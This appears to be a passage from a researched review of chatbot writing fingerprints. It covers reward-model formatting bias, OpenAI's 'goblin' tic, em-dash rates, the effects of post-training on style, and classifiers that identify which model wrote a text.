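*From Lists to Emojis* tried to reduce formatting bias by deleting the biased data, but this meant dropping 57% of the preference pairs, which made the reward model noticeably worse at recognizing good answers. A reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, worked better. Training discourages the quality score from tracking the number of list items or bold words, and developers can then discard the formatting score. This lowered the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy overall.

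*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) reported similar reductions, to 51.2% for bold and 52% for lists. The method trains a small classifier to predict from the reward model's internal state which answer has the feature, and penalizes the reward model for making this easy to predict. The new reward model was more accurate than the two-score method on difficult chat questions, picking the better answer 80.1% of the time compared with 72.8%, but less accurate on easier ones, at 93% compared with 97.2%. The team did not report whether a chatbot trained with this reward model uses fewer lists. They did train chatbots with a version that targets length, and one chatbot's average answer fell from 754 tokens to 679.

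Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models now penalize length after their developers tried to remove a preference for long answers. These models sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Benchmarks may encourage this overcorrection. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in one of the six parts of RewardBench2, a common test for reward models, the longer, more formatted answers are mostly the rejected ones. Tuning a reward model to do well on that part could produce a chatbot that avoids lists even where they would help.

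Real preferences vary too. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a set of 1,000 difficult test cases from Chatbot Arena votes in which people had rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. A good reward model therefore has to learn when people want formatting, which is harder than learning to ignore it.

### OpenAI's goblins

The most direct evidence that a reward caused a tic in a widely used chatbot comes from OpenAI's April 2026 account of its models' overuse of the word "goblin". The company began investigating in November 2025, after users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed some goblins and gremlins in its answers and asked colleagues to check for those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which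 did not seem alarming at the time.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated in responses written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions included being playful with language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

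The instructions could explain some of this, since a playful writer might well mention goblins. To see whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared answers its models had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

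The company applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model learned a general habit. As training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions.

This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison of finished models, because OpenAI could examine the reward itself and watch the habit grow during training, which outside researchers studying ChatGPT cannot do. It is still not a controlled experiment, in which the company would train the same model twice, with and without the reward. The reward may have favored playful answers in general, and goblins may have become more common because playful answers mention them more often. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same answer again would help settle this.

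Outsiders can't check most of the account. OpenAI gives only relative figures, so no one else knows how many answers originally mentioned goblins. It also doesn't say how many datasets it audited, how much higher the creature answers scored, or how it built the Nerdy reward. That reward may not have come from human preferences, so while the case shows that a reward can accidentally create a tic and that the tic can spread, it doesn't show that ordinary raters' tastes have the same effect.

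### How outputs re-enter training

Goblin mentions also continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. They became less frequent in GPT-5.4's responses, but that drop is weak evidence about training. The personality accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, and retiring it would have removed those even if the model itself hadn't changed. GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, provides better evidence. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

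OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. The reward favored a playful style, and some of the playful answers mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention goblins more often during reinforcement learning. Developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

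In this loop, once fine-tuning has made mentions of goblins more frequent, the same reward multiplies larger odds in the next round. The habit can also continue without further reward, since the model imitates examples that contain it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI does not say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from each source.

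To prevent a recurrence, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the model is told not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." Such an instruction can hide a tic from anyone who judges the model by its normal output, but the habit remains. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction. It did not report goblin rates for a model trained entirely after the fixes, which would be the best available test of its explanation.

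Chatbot outputs can also return to training through the public web. Juzek and Ward point out that today's language, including the words chatbots overuse, will become training data for future models. If scientists use ChatGPT to write abstracts full of "delve" and "underscore", a later base model will learn to overuse those words before any rater sees its answers. Comparing that base model with its post-trained version would then understate the role of post-training, because some of the base model's overuse would come from the post-training of earlier chatbots.

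## Models compared before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama word by word. Other researchers have compared grammar, formatting and punctuation in the same way, and some have examined the versions in between to find which stage of training changes a model most. But base models also have fingerprints, which can't come from post-training.

### Grammar and vocabulary

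Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared how models and people use grammar in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They collected six kinds of English text written by people, from academic writing to film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. Four of the models were the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which have no public base versions.

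The team counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The post-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. One sentence from GPT-4o contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." These models also used about 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations as people did. Nominalizations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The Llama base models used both features at rates closer to those of people.

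Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The larger post-trained Llama used "unease" 63 times as often as people did. The words that the base models overused most were mainly names and topic words, such as "bananas". The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it got stuck in one text and repeated the name 308 times.

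Reinhart and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to sort the texts by source using only the 66 features. It picked the correct source from the six models and the human writers 66% of the time, against 14% by chance. When it was wrong, it had usually confused the two sizes of the same kind of model. In grammar, then, the smaller Llama base model was closer to a base model nearly nine times its size than to its own post-trained version.

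Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) reached a similar result in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They also had models continue human texts, but scored the continuations on six broader dimensions, which Biber derived from features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from narrative to non-narrative writing. The benchmark measures how far a model's continuations lie from the human originals on each dimension, adjusts for how much the two halves of a human text normally differ, and combines the six results into one distance.

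In English, the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human writers. It differed from the human texts about as much as the two halves of those texts differed from each other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on a dimension where most post-trained models failed because they spelled out references that the human writers had left to context. Biber's analysis places nominalizations at the explicit end of that dimension, so the post-trained models' explicitness may partly be the same habit that Reinhart and colleagues measured.

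Newer base models may have been trained on other models' output, so Milička and colleagues included davinci-002, which predates that practice. Llama 3.1, one of the newer base models, still wrote more like people than davinci-002 did. Any chatbot text in its training data had evidently not given it a strong chatbot style.

The two kinds of model got different prompts, however. Base models continued the text, while post-trained models tended to summarize or rate it, so the team had to tell the post-trained models to continue in the same style. Such instructions can themselves change a model's style. With ChatGPT's long default instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 than like itself with the short instruction. The post-trained Llama also failed completely on some texts, which may account for part of its distance from the human writers. The result covers only English, because no true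 base model in the study could produce usable Czech.

Differences in how much models write can also make comparisons misleading. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compared eight Llama and Gemma base models with their post-trained versions. The models took over one side of human conversations, and Eberstadt measured how often they reused a grammatical structure from the other person's last turn. The post-trained models' replies contained more structures in total, so they overlapped more even with unrelated conversations. This made the post-trained models look more imitative. Their odds of reuse were 56% higher overall, but about 40% lower than the base models' among replies with the same number of structures. Reinhart and colleagues asked for texts of a fixed length and compared rates, so this problem is less likely to affect their results.

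*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer post-trained ones, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of other changes between model generations.

### Formatting

Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) built a detector, *SurfacePrint*, that uses only a text's typography. It reduces each text to 97 numbers, such as the shares of apostrophes that are curly, dashes that are em dashes, and bullet points that begin with an asterisk. Other features cover mathematical notation, computer code and spacing. A random forest uses these numbers to estimate whether a person or a model wrote the text. The team tested SurfacePrint on answers to programming and mathematics questions, simple explanations of everyday topics, and short stories.

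Scores are AUROC values, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen model text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Before comparing base and post-trained models, the team deleted all spaces and line breaks, because regular line breaks are such a strong clue that the detector might underuse the others.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
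|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.744 | 0.880 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.709 | 0.958 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.840 | 0.978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.754 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.771 | 0.917 |

Base models are already somewhat detectable, and post-training makes four of the five much easier to detect. The exception is Llama 2, a 2023 model, and the team suggests that its chat format added little structure. Olmo 3 changed the most. Its developers had included instructions with answers towards the end of base training, but its base version was still the hardest of the five to detect, so this early exposure can't explain much of the final style.

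These prompts also differed between the two versions, except for the story prompt. For example, the base models saw a programming question followed by "Brief answer:", while the post-trained models were told to be direct and to use code only when needed. Requests for brevity should reduce formatting, so the effect of post-training may be larger than the table shows.

SurfacePrint does not specify which texts the detector was trained on for this comparison, and this could bias the result in the opposite direction. If the texts came only from post-trained models, the detector would not have learned the base models' habits, and the base models would look more human than they are.

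The scores also measure only detection, so they don't show whether post-training makes chatbots easier to tell from one another.

### Em dashes

In *The Last Fingerprint*, independent researcher Freeburg (2026) measured em dash use in twelve post-trained models from five companies. The models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first without further instructions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid markdown. Each model produced about 10,000 words per condition, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote three essays per condition because of usage limits. The last column of the table counts headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists in the essays written without that instruction.

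| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Em dashes when told to avoid markdown | Markdown features per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
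| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Freeburg also counted em dashes in eight published essays by people. The essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. A high rate on its own therefore can't show that a model wrote an essay. The two Llama models were below the human range, with no em dashes in about 40,000 words. Freeburg checked that they weren't using double hyphens or shorter dashes instead.

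The instruction eliminated almost all markdown in every model, but its effect on em dashes, which it didn't mention, varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell by 98% and GPT-4.1's by only 14%. In a second experiment with four models, Freeburg added "Do not use em dashes." Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then used none, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57.

This makes em dashes less useful for attribution than the first column suggests. Someone who finds a text online rarely knows what prompt produced it, and Claude Opus 4.6 can rank among the models that use em dashes most or least, depending on the prompt. Small differences in the table also mean little, because GPT-5.4 used 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second with the same plain prompt.

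Freeburg then compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the post-trained model used none. If both versions used em dashes equally often, all four would still appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. The post-trained model's rate is more certain, since it had also used none in the roughly 20,000 words it wrote for the main experiment. Meta's post-training probably removed the model's occasional em dashes, but the base model's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words.

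### Is the em dash leftover markdown?

Freeburg argues that the em dash is "markdown leaking into prose". Base models train on a great deal of markdown from sites such as GitHub, where hyphens begin list items and rows of hyphens separate sections. According to this theory, a model learns to use dashes as dividers, and post-training strengthens the habit because raters like well-organized writing. When a user forbids markdown, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no function in markdown, so the theory depends on a general habit of dividing text carrying over from hyphens to em dashes.

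If that is right, models that use more markdown should also use more em dashes. They do to some extent in Freeburg's table, where the correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.57. But with only twelve models, that correlation could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 also used many em dashes with little markdown. Post-training that rewards organized writing could also increase both habits without either causing the other.

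The Llama base model fits the theory poorly because its training gave it a clear markdown habit but no em dash habit. Its ten essays contained 28 markdown features but only four em dashes, a rate about 15% of the human average. However, this is only one small model, and a base model asked for an essay may drift into kinds of writing where em dashes are rare.

The experiments with instructions can't show whether the theory is right, because either result fits it. Under the theory, a model that uses many em dashes had the tendency amplified by post-training, and one that uses few had it suppressed. Freeburg lists this as a limitation and suggests testing models trained on text with little markdown, which should use few em dashes even before post-training if the theory is right.

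There are at least two other explanations. The blogger Sean Goedecke has suggested that models picked up em dashes from digitized nineteenth-century books, which used them heavily. Raters might also find em dashes sophisticated. Freeburg objects that models more readily follow instructions to avoid other sophisticated marks, such as semicolons. But the study counted only em dashes and markdown, so it offers no evidence for this.

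A base model from a family that uses many em dashes would be more informative than Llama. Freeburg writes that no such model is public, but DeepSeek has released the base version of V3. If the base version uses few em dashes, post-training added most of those in the chat version. If it uses nearly as many as the chat version, the tendency came from base training, and researchers could look for its source in markdown or old books.

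### Which stage changes a model most

The Allen Institute releases versions of its OLMo models from each stage of post-training, and researchers have used them to find out at which stage a model's output becomes less varied.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure variety in *LLM Probability Concentration* with the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. They calculate it from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what it will write:

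branching factor = exp(total entropy ÷ number of tokens)

A branching factor of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were picking among four equally likely ones. Post-training typically reduces the branching factor two- to fivefold. The drop can be larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2, which leaves almost no variation in how the answer begins. That would help explain why chatbots have stock openings.

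OLMo 2 models wrote stories after each stage of post-training. In the model with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the model with 13 billion, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In another group of open models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. So preference tuning isn't always the main cause of the drop, even within one model family, although all of these figures come from a single story-writing task.

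In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the training data appear to matter at least as much as the method. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the Think version's variety. The developers then made Instruct by fine-tuning Think again with the same method, using answers from a broader set of sources, and this restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. A third line of models, trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

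Lost variety is related to tics, since a model that repeats itself will also repeat its stock phrases, but the two are different measurements. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 answers to each prompt and scored variety of meaning separately from variety of wording. For stories by the Think model, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 over post-training while variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the model was telling much the same story in different words. A chatbot could also do the opposite, using the word "tapestry" in a quarter of its stories while giving each a new plot.

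The branching factor is closer to style because it concerns the choice of tokens, but it only measures how many options a model has, so two models with the same factor could favor completely different words. Researchers would have to count a tic after each stage to find out which stage creates it. They could do this for Olmo 3, whose intermediate versions are public, using a word list or SurfacePrint's features.

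Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards styles it can already produce. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with a smaller post-trained Llama supplying one word whenever the base model's next-word prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning of an answer, and the base model's branching factor soon fell. This fits the mathematical result that preference tuning can amplify a habit but not introduce one that the starting model lacks. The experiment shows that a base model can continue in a chatbot's style once an answer has begun that way. Because the supplied words came from a post-trained model, it does not show that a base model would often begin that way by itself.

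### Fingerprints without post-training

The main evidence against tracing fingerprints to post-training alone is that base models have them too. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had six base models from different developers, each with about 7 billion parameters, continue web pages from the first 50 characters. A classifier trained on a million texts from each model identified the source of new texts with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% by chance. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens reached 49.2%.

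Many of the clues seem to come from how developers selected and cleaned their training text. For example, Markdown headings pointed to Mistral, while bullet characters and pieces of Chinese text pointed to Qwen2. Strings of the letter X pointed to Sarashina2, a Japanese model, probably because these strings had replaced email addresses and phone numbers in its training data.

Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models from scratch to test whether fingerprints would disappear if the training text was the same. A classifier could still distinguish three models of different sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 55.6% accuracy, where chance was 33.3%. The team next trained three models with the same size, text and settings but different random seeds, which determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. The classifier still identified the right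 model 46.1% of the time.

At 46% accuracy, the classifier's guess about a single text is very weak evidence, but guesses about many texts from the same model can be combined. If the classifier's mistakes were independent and evenly divided between the two wrong models, a vote over 100 texts would pick the right model about 98% of the time.

The differences shrank when the team trained models for longer, up to a trillion tokens. Olmo 3's base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion, so the effect of the seed alone may be faint in a modern model. But competing companies also use different training text, and differences in text produced much stronger fingerprints in this study.

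Fine-tuning didn't erase the differences either. The team fine-tuned small models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. The classifier identified the models with 40.8% accuracy when they started from different base models and trained on the same examples in the same order, and with 40.3% accuracy when they started from the same base model and trained on the examples in different orders. So some of the base model's fingerprint survives fine-tuning, and fine-tuning adds accidental differences of its own. But this training was brief compared with a commercial chatbot's, which might remove more of the base model's fingerprint.

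### What post-training explains

Few of the clues that exposed Suzuki and colleagues' base models would help identify a chatbot's answer. The base models imitated web pages, including their tags and leftover markup, which a chatbot seldom has reason to write. The tics that people associate with chatbots are mostly different. Post-training is the best explanation for the participial clauses, the nominalizations and words such as "unease", because Llama's base versions used them at rates much closer to those of human writers. It probably also explains much of the formatting and the absence of em dashes in Llama. It is only a plausible explanation for the many em dashes in GPT-4.1 and Claude, because no one outside the companies that make them can examine their base models.

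Other habits mostly survive post-training. Reinhart and colleagues found that all four Llama models, base and post-trained, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used words such as "barely" and "nearly" less often. Both GPT-4o models did the reverse. Since Llama's base models already had these habits, post-training can't have created them, but they still help to distinguish Llama from GPT-4o.

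Sun and colleagues could also tell base models apart, though less accurately than post-trained ones. If a developer trained away every well-known tic, readers would find the chatbot harder to recognize, but a classifier with enough text could probably still identify it.

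## Classifiers that name the source model

A person who reads a lot of chatbot output may learn to recognize a few tics, but a trained classifier can combine thousands of small differences, many of them in words as ordinary as "the", to guess which model wrote a text. In favorable conditions these guesses are nearly always right. They are less reliable when someone has edited the text, when the task left little room for variation, and especially when the source isn't one of the models the classifier was trained to recognize.

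### How such a classifier works

Researchers send the same prompts to every model so that an answer's topic can't reveal its source. They label each answer with the model that wrote it, train a classifier on most of the answers, and count how often it names the right model for the rest. If all the models wrote identically, the classifier could do no better than chance, which is 20% for five models.

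Sun and colleagues ran the large test that much of the later work follows. They gave prompts from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, to five chatbots available in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They then trained a classifier to predict which chatbot wrote an answer from its first 512 tokens. They built the classifier from LLM2vec, a language model adapted to represent a text as a list of numbers (an embedding), trained it on 10,000 answers per chatbot and tested it on the other 1,000.

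The classifier picked the right chatbot out of five 97.1% of the time. When it chose between only two of them, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9% across pairs. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance.

The classifier could tell which of the five chatbots wrote an answer with about 50% accuracy from the first token alone. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that post-training can leave a model with hardly any variation in how it begins its answers. Accuracy rose when the classifier had more of the answer to work from, but levelled off after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

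These scores depend on the classifier as well as on the models. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached only 91.1% on the same five chatbots, so a low score in another study may reflect a weak classifier. The method used to pick each token made little difference. Sun and colleagues had one Llama model write answers with four common methods, and a classifier choosing between two of them was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

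### Which clues matter

Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways and repeated the test to find out what the classifier relies on. The table shows the results for the five chatbots and for the base and post-trained versions of four smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B).

| Text given to the classifier | Five chatbots (chance 20%) | Four post-trained open models (chance 25%) | Their base versions (chance 25%) |
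|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

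Shuffling the words destroys grammar and the order of ideas but keeps the vocabulary, and the classifier still told the chatbots apart with 88.9% accuracy. A much simpler program that only weighs how often an answer uses each word and two-word phrase reached 85.5%. Shuffling the letters destroys the vocabulary too, and accuracy fell to 39.1%. Some of that remaining accuracy may come from the length of the answers, since all five chatbots use letters at almost the same rates.

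To test formatting, the team replaced everything except markdown with "xxx", which left the classifier only the positions of headings, lists, bold or italic type, and code blocks. It still identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time. Many answers can be identified from either their vocabulary or their formatting, so these percentages overlap and can't show how much of the fingerprint comes from each.

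GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, translations and summaries. Sun and colleagues conclude from the high scores that the meaning of an answer reveals more about its source than the exact words do. That may be too strong, because a paraphrase also keeps the order of the points, the level of detail, roughly the length and often much of the vocabulary, and the new classifier could learn from all of these. Accuracy fell to 58.1% with one-paragraph summaries, which remove most of these features.

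Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text. The one that scored 91.4% on paraphrases was trained on thousands of GPT-4o mini's paraphrases, each labeled with the chatbot that wrote the original. The score shows that a paraphrase still contains clues to its source, but a classifier trained only on ordinary answers could do much worse at detecting them.

In one test, they trained classifiers on the open models' answers to one of four sets of prompts and tested them on answers to the other three. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%, so the clues the classifiers used were not specific to one set of prompts.

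Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, found much the same pattern in image captions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL each describe 10,000 images using three prompts, which gave 30,000 captions per model. A classifier identified the right model 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In tests with three of the models, where chance was 33.3%, shuffling the words left accuracy at 99.4%, while shuffling the letters reduced it to 34.5%. Accuracy on paraphrased captions was about 96% to 98%.

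Tao and colleagues also reduced each caption to a list of keywords, and a classifier could still identify the source 92.9% of the time. The three models captioned the same images, so the captions must have differed in the details they included or in the words used to describe them. Gemini often described the camera angle, for example, while Claude described the lighting. When the team used the captions to generate new images, a classifier given only those images identified the source just 49.9% of the time. Either the captions differ less in content than in wording, or, as Tao and colleagues think more likely, the image generator ignored many of the details.

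### Base models in the same test

The table's gap in accuracy between the base models (87.3%) and their post-trained versions (96.3%) may not come from post-training alone, because the prompts and sampling settings also differed. The post-trained models answered questions from UltraChat, while the base models continued text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The post-trained models always chose the most probable next token, while the base models sampled with some randomness and a repetition penalty. A clean test of how much post-training adds to a fingerprint would use the same prompts and settings for both versions.

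The gap also comes almost entirely from one pair of models. A classifier told the base versions of Llama and Qwen apart 81.7% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the post-trained versions. For each of the other five pairs, the two scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Post-training may well have made Llama and Qwen easier to distinguish, but the other pairs were already about as distinct as the test could measure.

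Base models and chatbots differ more clearly in the kinds of clue that identify them than in the classifier's overall scores. Removing punctuation and formatting lowered the score by 12 points on base models and only 2 on the chatbots. Base models' fingerprints therefore seem to depend more on symbols, which fits the leftover web markup that Suzuki and colleagues found. Formatting marks alone were nearly useless for identifying base models, at 38.5%, but this could partly be because a model has less reason to use headings and lists when continuing a web page than when answering a user's question.

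### Newer models and edited text

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) tested eight more recent models, each from a different family: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small 3.2. Each model answered 799 open-ended prompts in English and the same prompts in Persian and Chinese. The team trained a simple statistical classifier on measures of each answer's layout, grammar and vocabulary, together with an embedding of the answer. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data.

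The classifier was right 81.4% of the time in English, where chance was 12.5%. Modarres and colleagues used a simpler classifier than the earlier test, had it choose among more models, and trained it on only about 640 answers per model instead of 10,000. Its lower score than the earlier 97.1% therefore doesn't mean that chatbots have become more alike.

They also measured how accuracy changed as they removed clues from the answers or had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them.

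| Text given to the classifier | English | Persian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| First and last words removed | 76.1% | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Capitals, punctuation, symbols and emoji also removed | 67.0% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| About a third of sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| Whole answer paraphrased | 71.9% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
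| Whole answer paraphrased and all the above clues removed | 55.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The first step removed 15 words from each end of most answers. That alone lowered the classifier's score in English by about 5 points, presumably because stock openings and closings often identify a model. Paraphrasing a third of the sentences lowered the score by less than 4 points. The classifier still picked the right model more than half the time on the most heavily altered English answers.

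The team recalculated all the measurements for each altered version and apparently trained a new classifier on it. If so, these figures have the same limitation as those of Sun and colleagues. In addition, a single language model did all the paraphrasing. Its edits may be more uniform than those of many people, so the results may not carry over to human editing.

### How much the task and language matter

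The task a user requests can affect the classifier's accuracy more than later editing does. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three of their four sets of prompts and tested it on the fourth, which had 40 prompts for each of five tasks. Eight models answered each prompt, giving 320 answers per task.

| Task | Accuracy (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| Giving an argument or advice | 95.3% |
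| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explaining a concept | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

When a user supplies a passage to rewrite, it already fixes much of the wording and structure, which leaves less room for the model's own habits. Many people use chatbots to edit their drafts, and high scores on essays and stories written from scratch are weak evidence that a classifier can name the model that edited a draft.

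Results also varied between models: on rewritten passages, the classifier correctly identified 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers but 12.5% of GPT-4.1's. On combined notes, it identified all 40 of Claude's answers and 15% of GPT-4.1's. Claude may keep more of its own style in such tasks. The classifier may also have attributed many of the other models' answers to Claude, which would raise Claude's score without making the label "Claude" more trustworthy.

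Some of the fingerprint remains in rewritten passages. For each prompt, the team averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted this average from each embedding, which removes much of the prompt's influence. Accuracy rose to 48.8% for rewriting and 53.1% for combined notes. This method requires answers from every candidate model to the same prompt, which are seldom available for a text of unknown origin.

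Accuracy does not always drop this much on new kinds of text. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retested the method of Sun and colleagues on texts of 90 to 220 words by one model from each of five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral. They trained it on about 30,000 texts per family, consisting of news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. It was right on 99.6% of new texts of these kinds and 95.0% of patents and answers for a technical forum, where chance would give 20%. Accuracy fell much further on newer versions of the models.

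Ko and colleagues also introduced a method called ATLAS, which performed better on the unfamiliar kinds of text, scoring 98.0%. It adapts a copy of a language model to each family's writing and attributes a text to the family whose copy assigns its words the highest probability. ATLAS limits the influence of any single token so that one very unusual word can't decide the result.

Moving a classifier to another language has a much larger effect on accuracy. For the table of altered texts, Modarres and colleagues trained and tested within each language. When they trained in one language and tested in another, accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 39.0%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Part of this drop occurred because the team had to leave out vocabulary, the strongest single clue in English, since the languages share few words, and because one of the grammar tools was built for English. The fingerprints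 may be more alike across languages than these scores suggest, but a classifier trained on English is still unreliable for identifying which model wrote a Persian text.

### Short excerpts and whole books

A longer text gives a classifier more evidence. Modarres and colleagues tested excerpts from answers of at least 400 words, after paraphrasing the answers and removing all the clues listed in their table, the heaviest alteration they tried. Given 50 words from the beginning or middle, the classifier named the right model about 22% of the time. Accuracy was about 27% with the last 50 words and about 50% with the whole answer. It was higher at every length for unaltered answers. A couple of hundred unaltered words can be enough if a classifier has plenty of training data, as Ko and colleagues' 99.6% accuracy shows.

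In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write 325 books, averaging about 49,000 words. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. Each model wrote an outline and then the book in segments, using a running summary of what it had already written. The team removed about 1,500 tokens from each end of every book, because titles and similar text there could have identified the model.

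The best method named the right model for 94% of new books in familiar genres, where chance was 10%. In genres it had not seen from that model, the best result was 89%.

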